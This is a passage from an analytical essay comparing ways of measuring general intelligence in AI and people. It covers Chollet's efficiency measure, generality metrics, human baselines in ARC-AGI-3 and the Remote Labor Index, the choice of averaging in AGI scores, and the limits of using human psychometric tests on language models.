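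Generalisation difficulty is how much the solution has to differ from one that would have been enough in training. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the next number, −0.1, is also true. A learner that had kept both examples and compared the new number with the nearest one would have been right. So Chollet doesn't think the simplest explanation of past experience is always the best preparation for new situations.

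For example, suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, where the skill and the value of the task are both 1. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The quick learner needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow learner has to see the same examples many times to learn them, which brings its experience to 0.9, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

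Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about whether efficiency matters. They would call a machine intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments, even if it only looked up answers in a gigantic table. They also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Agents that learn quickly from experience score higher on their measure, but it doesn't take into account how much knowledge an agent starts with or how much computing it does.

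Legg and Hutter measure one kind of generality, success in many environments, and Chollet measures another, the ability to learn. By Chollet's measure, an experienced surgeon shows little intelligence in a routine operation because she already knows how to do it, yet her patients would still prefer her to a brilliant beginner. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

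#### Why Chollet built people in

Chollet's formula has no explicit reference to people, but somebody has to choose which tasks it covers and how much value each one has. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale and calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary.

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. If researchers tested people on running, swimming and throwing, the scores would probably all correlate, and a general factor of fitness would emerge. Human bodies evolved mainly for life on the African savanna, yet people climb Everest and play basketball. But even the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human intelligence also extends well beyond the problems it evolved to solve, but covers only a small part of all conceivable problems.

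His evidence includes a puzzle about routes. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a flat map. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. This is better evidence that people are specialised than LeCun's count of possible tasks, because nearly all the tasks in that count have no pattern, whereas finding a long route is easy to explain and a simple rule does fairly well at it. However, a person who learns the rule can follow it, so the experiment tests what people can do by intuition.

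Chollet also had a practical reason for basing his measure on people. A fair comparison of how well a person and a machine learn has to account for what each already knows, and nobody can measure that exactly. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, his uses Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers can't calculate it. He therefore recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge. He takes people's starting knowledge to be what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge: that the world contains lasting objects, that some things act towards goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that space has a basic geometry.

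Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses only this knowledge. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One task is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The tasks contain no words or pictures of familiar things. Every task is different, so memorising solutions shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-3 is a later benchmark in the same series.

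ARC is much narrower than the definition of intelligence behind it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) tries to apply the definition more directly with a proposed "g-index", a version of Chollet's measure that a computer can calculate.

Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This seems unfair, because Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree. Calling something fairly general is no more contradictory than calling a person fairly tall.

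### Separating generality from capability

Neither measure distinguishes an agent that can do a wide range of easy tasks from one that can do a few very hard ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, score generality separately from capability. They call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one, so a simple household assistant could be very general without being clever.

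They start by plotting the share of tasks an agent succeeds at, ψ, against the difficulty of the tasks, h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. They then calculate the spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

M is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. Generality is 1/S, so a smaller spread means a more general agent. They also rescale it to run from −1 to 1. Suppose three pupils take a test with difficulties from 0 to 10:

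| Pupil | What the pupil can do | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Carla | Nothing below difficulty 5, everything above it | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

An ordinary test with the same number of questions at each difficulty would give all three the same mark. Anna's results are much more predictable, because anyone who knows how hard a task is can tell whether she can do it. Ben may have learned some topics and ignored others.

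Unlike *g*, this measure can describe one person, because it doesn't depend on how other people did. When 496 people attempted 23 maze puzzles, their average generality was 0.31, but about 13% scored below zero, which means they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. The scores showed no strong general factor, though some individuals were very general.

In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters such as a, d, g, j. Two of the programs, designed for regular steps through the alphabet, did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of that kind but failed easy ones of other kinds. People were also more general than macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted pictures. On a set of simple learning problems, however, basic learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

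Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cautiously conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. However, most of these tests contain only one kind of task. Someone who can do every maze up to a certain difficulty is general at mazes, but we can't tell from the score whether they could also learn Norwegian or repair a boiler.

The result also depends on how researchers measure difficulty. The paper compares 419 programs that identify species of iris from the size of their petals and sepals. By one measure, a flower is difficult if the flowers most similar to it belong to other species. By another, it is difficult if a program has to check many conditions to identify it. Switching from the first measure to the second changes which program is most general and which is most capable.

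How difficulty is defined could matter a great deal when comparing people with machines, because of Moravec's paradox. People fail at some tasks that need very little computing and succeed at some that need a lot, so they look specialised if difficulty means the amount of computing a task needs. If it means how hard people find a task, people will look general almost by definition, and a calculator will look very odd.

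### Whether the choice of tasks can be avoided

Leike and Hutter prove that one way of comparing agents without weighting tasks fails if the range includes every computable environment. Under this method, one agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No agent is ever better than another in this sense, because wherever two agents behave differently, somebody can design an environment that brings them both to that point, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. Even an agent that never does anything will do better than AIXI in some environments.

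Within a narrower range of tasks, one agent can be better than another at everything. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which uses an earlier version of the generality measure, points out that if two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. But this holds only for the tasks in the test, ordered by the chosen measure of difficulty.

Each of these measures requires someone to choose what counts. Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, Chollet a scope and the value of each task, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues a set of tasks and a measure of difficulty. Majumdar reached a similar conclusion about his weighted average, and the more sophisticated mathematics of the other measures doesn't remove the need to choose. We can say how general people are only relative to such a choice.

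The answer can still be a matter of fact once we choose a range of tasks, just as we can say whether a car is fast once we know whether to compare it with family cars or racing cars. But a wider range can make intelligence harder to measure. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, so nobody can work out a person's score. Researchers can give Chollet's puzzles to both people and machines, partly because he chose puzzles that suit people.

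## How people are turned into a yardstick for AI

Anyone who wants to call an AI system human-level has to decide which tasks to set, which people to compare it with, what help each side may use and how to combine the results. Researchers make these decisions differently, so the same model can score well above people or far below them.

### Jobs and percentiles

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and progress is measured by the share of those jobs they can do acceptably. Employers routinely judge whether someone can do a job without a theory of intelligence.

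The share of jobs a machine can do depends on whether one counts occupations or individual jobs. Suppose a town has 1,000 drivers, 10 translators and 10 proofreaders, and a machine can translate and proofread but not drive. It can do two of the three occupations, or 67%, but fewer than 2% of the jobs. Nilsson's standard also compares the machine with humanity as a whole, since no one person can do every job. A machine that could do 30% of all occupations would fall well short of that standard but still be far more versatile than any employee.

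*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares AI systems with percentiles of human performance, and rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system beats everyone. A competent AGI has to be competent at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at a lower level, "emerging", which is for systems about as good as an unskilled person.

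A machine's rating depends heavily on which adults count as "skilled". For writing in English, the comparison is only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Someone who plays chess every weekend could probably beat 90% of all adults but would lose to most tournament players. A machine that played at the same level would be rated expert in a comparison with all adults, and below competent in a comparison with tournament players.

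The AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra against more than a dozen proposed tests and frameworks, including these two, and concluded that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

### Ten equally weighted domains

*A Definition of AGI* produces a single score by making each of its ten areas of cognition, or domains, worth 10% of the total. These are the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, as a percentage of the marks available in each domain:

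| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model got any marks for storing new long-term memories, such as what a user told it the day before. Both got low marks for speed because, although they could read, write and do simple arithmetic quickly, they got nothing for tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer.

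A score of 100% is supposed to represent a well-educated adult, but plenty of people with degrees would get both of these sample questions wrong: what shape a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule has, and what role Iran's Guardian Council plays. According to the paper, 100% means mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree. A typical graduate would therefore score lower, but it isn't clear how much lower, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't show how far it was behind an actual graduate. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize existing measures, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

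Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, but modest changes to the weighting make little difference to GPT-5's score. Leaving out speed raises it from 57% to 60%, and treating the two kinds of long-term memory as one domain raises it to 61%.

The scores on the website for *A Definition of AGI* are now old and include no model later than GPT-5. In October 2025 the researchers thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but these scores are not recent enough to check that.

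### How the choice of average changes the score

If a system gets full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth, its arithmetic mean is 90%. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each domain as well as the total.

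Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Both averages belong to a family with one adjustable number, p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. If a system has full marks in the other nine domains, its score in the tenth affects the averages like this:

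| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The choice of average makes little difference when the weakest score is 50% but a large difference when it is close to zero. It also affects what a developer has reason to work on. Raising GPT-5's long-term memory storage score from 0 to 30% would add only 3 points to its arithmetic mean, the same as a 30-point improvement in any other domain, but it would raise the geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

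Fourati's own measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (Fourati used a slightly higher total for GPT-5 than the 57% in the table above.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces a score of zero with one-millionth so that the formula still works. Using one-billionth instead would halve the result to about 8%, so the 16% mostly reflects how small a number Fourati chose rather than GPT-5's abilities.

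Fourati argues that abilities depend on each other, so the weakest can hold back the whole system. This is plausible for many kinds of work, but a geometric mean gives strange results for people. A blind professor might score 0 for visual processing and therefore 0 overall, though nobody would conclude she lacked general intelligence. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had an above-average IQ.

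Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, and that these scores are closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match.

### Profiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten faculties but don't calculate a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. The researchers leave speed off the list, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, but they still want people to measure it.

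They propose three stages:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers haven't seen.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it should have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Burnell and colleagues chose this minimum because many real tasks need knowledge people usually get from formal education. This sets a higher standard than a sample of all adults would, especially in countries where many people leave school early.

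According to the paper, a system that beats the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, roughly as ordinary mental tests do, about one person in eleven would be. Beating the median in every faculty is therefore a harder standard than beating half of people. Even so, with that correlation, about ten people in eleven would do better in at least one faculty than a system that only just met this standard, though not all in the same faculty.

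The only profiles in the paper are of three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues think there are too few good tests to profile real ones reliably. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Which people set the standard

Suppose an AI system scores 70% on a university chemistry exam. The median adult would score 15%, a typical graduate 30% and a working chemist 85%. Humanity as a whole would score 100%, because for every question somebody in the world knows the answer. A journalist could truthfully report either that AI had overtaken people at chemistry or that it hadn't, depending on which of these scores they compared it with.

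ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the environments in ARC-AGI-3, which are small games. This claim is about people as a group, because ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145, or 42%, were complete solutions. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the twelve who tried one of the hardest did.

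The rule also lets in some games that most people would fail. If each person has only a 10% chance of finishing a game, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two out of ten will finish it. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games, so a few such games could easily have passed by luck.

The earlier benchmarks used even smaller groups. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the private tasks in the first ARC-AGI and scored 97% and 98%. Between two and ten people tried each task in ARC-AGI-2, and at least two solved it. These results show that people can solve the tasks without special training, but we can't learn much about the median adult from two testers.

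### How ARC-AGI-3 compares actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes 135 games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so it scores how many actions a system needs:

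score for a level = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize caps the score for each level at 115% and gives later levels more weight. A system that solved every game but took twice as many actions as the baseline on every level would score only 25% overall.

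The Decoder warned at the launch in March 2026 that people and machines were scored on different scales. People's 100% meant that at least one person had finished each game, while the best models' score of under 1% was based on the square of their efficiency. A forum user called momom2 went further and called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen a measure that guaranteed the gap.

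The criticism of the scale is fair, but people could also finish much more than models could. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level by July. Eight of the eleven people who tried it finished all six levels.

ARC Prize first took the baseline from the second-best player, then changed it to the median player, which raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But the median is calculated only from people who completed the level. In another public game, twelve people tried and two finished, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two. The median participant completed two of the six levels, so under the scoring rule that person could get no more than 14%, however few actions they used.

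### Pay, time and tools

Nearly 500 members of the public came to a centre in San Francisco to test the games. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished. Each person could try each game only once. Staff asked people to stop after 20 minutes and made them stop after 30.

Most people who failed had given up long before that. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones. Every game paid the same $5, so someone who was stuck had a good reason to move on to an easier one. A larger bonus for difficult games might well have raised the human results. ARC Prize excluded a few participants who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised the results.

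AI systems worked under different limits. Only moves count as actions, so a model can compute at length between moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level, but by then the model could score at most 4% on that level. People could also think without penalty, but they had a time limit.

Cost doesn't affect the score either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best run on the standard setup cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

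It is harder to give people and models equal tools. The human testers had no scratch pad and could not write code. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward its own notes. On the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, using features that its developer designed. People remember their recent thoughts without special help, so in that respect the adapted setup seems closer to the human test. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that interface.

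Burnell and colleagues give a more general example of the problem. If an AI system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well the system searches. Giving people the same access makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give more recent scores for ARC-AGI-3:

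| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch. Within eight months, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup but not the adapted one, so even the models' ranking depends on how ARC Prize runs the test.

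Comparing scores across the two columns exaggerates the speed of progress. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, a widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compared GPT-5.6 on the standard setup with GPT-6 Astra on the other. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning setting, and it did better with reasoning turned off than on the lowest setting. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Much of its difficulty on the standard setup therefore seems to have come from keeping track of its own work rather than from understanding the games.

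GPT-6 Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people, even in games the systems could finish. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn this kind of game at least as efficiently as the people ARC Prize tested. But the games all have fixed rules and a definite goal, and are much simpler than most situations outside a test.

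The low scores in March are also weak evidence of how far AI was from people in general. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed around tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard, and ARC Prize replaces each benchmark as models catch up. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If the best models score close to zero on it, that will be partly because the designers looked for tasks those models couldn't do.

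### Paid projects as the test

The Remote Labor Index is closer to Nilsson's employment test. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), using 240 real freelance projects in areas such as animation, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent gets each project's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects, in October 2025.

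In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September, scored about 21%.

The agent is compared with a professional in each field, a much higher standard than an educated adult. Most graduates couldn't produce a usable animation, and no single freelancer could do all 240 projects well. An agent that succeeds at 41.3% of the projects is probably more versatile than any of the professionals it is compared with, though less reliable than each of them at their own work.

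Professionals, however, would probably score below 100%. If a second, equally good animator did the same project, the judges would sometimes prefer the first version. If they did so half the time, the second animator would score 50%, and 41.3% would look much closer to the human level. The second animator's real score would probably be higher, because equally good work counts as a success. Paying a second group of freelancers to do the same projects would settle the question and give the index a proper human baseline.

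The index also leaves out in-person work, such as nursing or plumbing, which Nilsson's test would include. It gives no credit for a project that is nearly right. If an agent makes a good animation but gets the last few seconds wrong, it fails, even though the client might pay somebody for an hour to fix it.

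## Arguments for and against people as the reference point

Nilsson's employment test, the ten-domain score and the ARC-AGI games all measure machines against people, though they use different groups of people. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues want the field to stop measuring progress this way. Melanie Mitchell thinks comparing machines with people is still worthwhile, but she distrusts most of the comparisons AI researchers make.

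### People as the only agreed example

Anyone who wants to build or measure a broad intelligence needs an example of one, and people are the only example most researchers accept. *A Definition of AGI* starts from this argument. Chollet gives a stronger version, arguing that intelligence can only be measured against a definite range of tasks. He thinks the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can currently describe and test, though he accepts that very different intelligences could exist and be valuable.

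Goldfeder and colleagues object that calling people general is circular. The reasoning they have in mind goes like this:

1. An intelligence is general if it can do the range of things that people can do.
2. People can do the range of things that people can do.
3. Therefore people are general.

The conclusion follows only because of how the first step defines "general". An argument of the same form could show that crows are general. Goldfeder and colleagues find this mistake both in the claim that an educated adult is general and in the claim that humanity is general because its members can specialise in anything.

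This is a good objection to presenting human generality as a discovery, but not to using people as a standard. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined as the length of a metal bar kept near Paris. Nobody could discover that the bar was a metre long, but engineers could still use copies of it to measure bridges. "As capable as a person" could work in a similar way, though less precisely, because people differ in schooling, culture and the tools they use. Majumdar therefore calls the human level a "sociological comparison" and not a definition.

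A single example also can't show what all intelligences have in common. The 2020 paper *Human ≠ AGI* argued that people are not general, and that writers are wrong to treat human-level AI and AGI as the same thing. Korteling and colleagues (2021) argued in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* that human intelligence is just one of many possible forms. People seem very intelligent compared with other animals, but perhaps not on a scale from zero to the most intelligence physics allows. Human nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at most, and psychologists have described more than 200 biases in human thinking.

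Korteling and colleagues instead define intelligence as "the capacity to realize complex goals". Because of Moravec's paradox, they warn against judging complexity by how hard people find a task. The definition doesn't mention people, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly how much computation a brain does when it recognises a friend.

### A century of mental tests

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to test mental abilities and what scores are typical, so AI researchers who borrow their tests don't have to start from nothing. Burnell and colleagues draw on this work for their list of faculties. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) calls psychometrics, the science of mental testing, the most mature discipline for evaluating intelligence, but also the most centred on people.

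Those tests may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. A more realistic example is a memory test that involves repeating digits backwards. People who can do this with long strings tend to reason well too, so the task is useful in an intelligence test. A phone can reverse a million digits, but this is no evidence that it can reason.

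A fair comparison needs what psychologists call measurement invariance. They often model a person's score on a question like this:

score = α + λ × trait + noise

Here the trait is whatever the question is supposed to measure, α is the average score of a test-taker with none of it, and λ is how much the average score rises with each unit of it. The question is invariant if people and machines with the same amount of the trait are equally likely to get any given score. Suppose α is 10 and λ is 2 for people, so a score of 30 suggests a trait level of 10. A language model that saw similar questions in training might have the same λ but an α of 26, so its score of 30 would suggest a trait level of only 2.

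Personality questionnaires show how this can go wrong. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three language models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Sühr and colleagues note that such answers can look human. If a model gives 5 out of 5 to both "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved", the scoring reverses the second answer to 1, so the average is 3. Human averages on one such questionnaire range from about 2.9 to 3.7, so the model seems to have an ordinary personality.

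*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and morality, and concluded that using human tests on models is dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its human comparison group was small.

These results are weaker evidence against tests of ability. A model's description of itself as outgoing may be false, but a correct solution to an unfamiliar equation shows that the model can solve that equation. It is harder to tell what else the model can do. A person who passes the bar exam probably also knows not to invent court cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. Sühr and colleagues blame this kind of mistake partly on people trusting AI because of its exam results, though they don't show that those lawyers trusted it for that reason.

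*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) replies that when a test doesn't work on a model, the method may be at fault and the model may still have the trait. It recommends redesigning the test for machines. This seems sensible, but a redesigned test lacks the century of human scores that were a large part of the reason for borrowing human tests.

Researchers would also need a representative sample of models to check a new test, and it isn't clear what would count as one. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. Researchers haven't agreed whether to treat a model as one individual or as a whole population.

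### A familiar standard and a jagged profile

Another advantage of the human standard is that everybody knows roughly what people can do. Few voters or managers would learn much from hearing that a model scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but most would understand the claim that it keeps accounts as well as a trained bookkeeper.

However, they might also assume that it can do other things a bookkeeper can. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. In a word problem she gives as an example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested substantially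 worse at such problems. This may not be true of current models.

Mitchell's claim can be true even though AI test scores have a strong general factor. The general factor means that models that are better than others at mathematics tend to be better at programming too, but a model that solves one problem may still fail a slightly reworded version.

The human standard also changes over time. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people kept asking more of machines, until beating experts at chess or Go was no longer enough and they also expected PhD-level mathematics and prizewinning fiction. Korteling and colleagues quote a definition of AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. By that definition, a task stops being part of AI once computers do it better than people.

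Even with a fixed standard, a system with uneven abilities has no single point at which it equals a person. If a system reached the level of an average adult at arithmetic in 2020, at conversation in 2024 and at housework in 2032, it would probably be far ahead of people at arithmetic and conversation by 2032. Korteling and colleagues conclude that the moment when AI matches people will be hard to define meaningfully.

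A defender of the human standard can reply that researchers only have to choose a rule and state it. The system reaches the human level in 2032 if it must match people at everything, and in 2024 if it must match them at most things. Either rule makes the claim testable, but a forecaster who doesn't say which one they mean could be off by eight years without being wrong about the technology.

### Abilities that people lack

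A human standard can also miss useful abilities. If a well-educated adult scores 100%, a system that could do everything such an adult can do and predict the shapes of proteins would also score 100%. Researchers could treat the human level as a minimum and report other abilities separately. But the list of things people can't do is endless, so someone would have to decide which are worth reporting.

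Goldfeder and colleagues think the human standard also misdirects research, because it encourages developers to copy people when machines could do more good where people are weak, such as statistics with many variables. Korteling and colleagues similarly recommend building systems that make up for human limitations. A team of people and machines with the same biases would gain less from working together.

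In a 2026 article in *Science*, José Hernández-Orallo and others also object to treating AI progress as a single ladder towards the human level. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the University of Cambridge, they propose asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for its role, whether people who work with it become more capable or lose skills, and whether its wider effect on society is good. These questions are useful for deciding whether to use a system, but they don't measure how capable it is.

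The history of AI since 2021 is some evidence against the claim that imitating people misdirects research. Korteling and colleagues expected that AI "partners" with many human qualities would be very difficult to build and would add relatively little, and that collections of narrow systems would matter most in the short and medium term. ChatGPT, which its developers had trained to predict human writing, appeared about 20 months later and could help with a very wide range of tasks. Learning from human writing has therefore been productive, even if matching people is the wrong final goal. AlphaFold is an equally good example for the other side, since nobody could have made it by copying how people predict protein shapes.

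### Three criteria for a better definition

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of the field's goal has to meet three criteria. It must be feasible, meaning that the goal is possible in theory. It must be consistent, so a definition that claims to describe generality must describe something really general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that the best-known definitions each fail at least one:

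| Definition | Criterion failed | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency (*A Definition of AGI*) | Consistent | People are not general |
| Does nearly any cognitive task that people can (Hassabis) | Consistent | It is centred on people and seems to leave out physical tasks |
| Learns new skills efficiently over a range of tasks (Chollet) | Consistent | Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
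| Performs a wide range of tasks at or above the human level (Morris and colleagues) | Feasible | Doing so much without having to adapt would take unlimited resources |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Feasible | It covers every computable environment |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Assessable | The list of tasks keeps growing |

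They list OpenAI's wording twice. In one of those listings, they credit it to Morris and colleagues and reject it as inconsistent because it covers only paid work.

The criteria are reasonable, but some of the rejections aren't. Most of the definitions that fail on consistency would pass if they said "human-level" instead of "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because people who believe their own intelligence is general will set the goal too low. That is a good reason to change the name, but the definitions could still describe something worth building.

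The case against Morris and colleagues is weaker because their definition requires a wide range of tasks, not an infinite one. People with finite resources together already do every job in the economy, so no theorem about infinite tasks rules out a machine that does the same. The machine could consist of many specialised parts, which is how Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building large systems.

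OpenAI's definition is vague, but researchers could still test systems against it as the list of tasks grows. Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the prices of a sample of goods and updating the sample as people buy new things. Researchers could sample jobs in the same way, and the Remote Labor Index already does something similar with freelance projects.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

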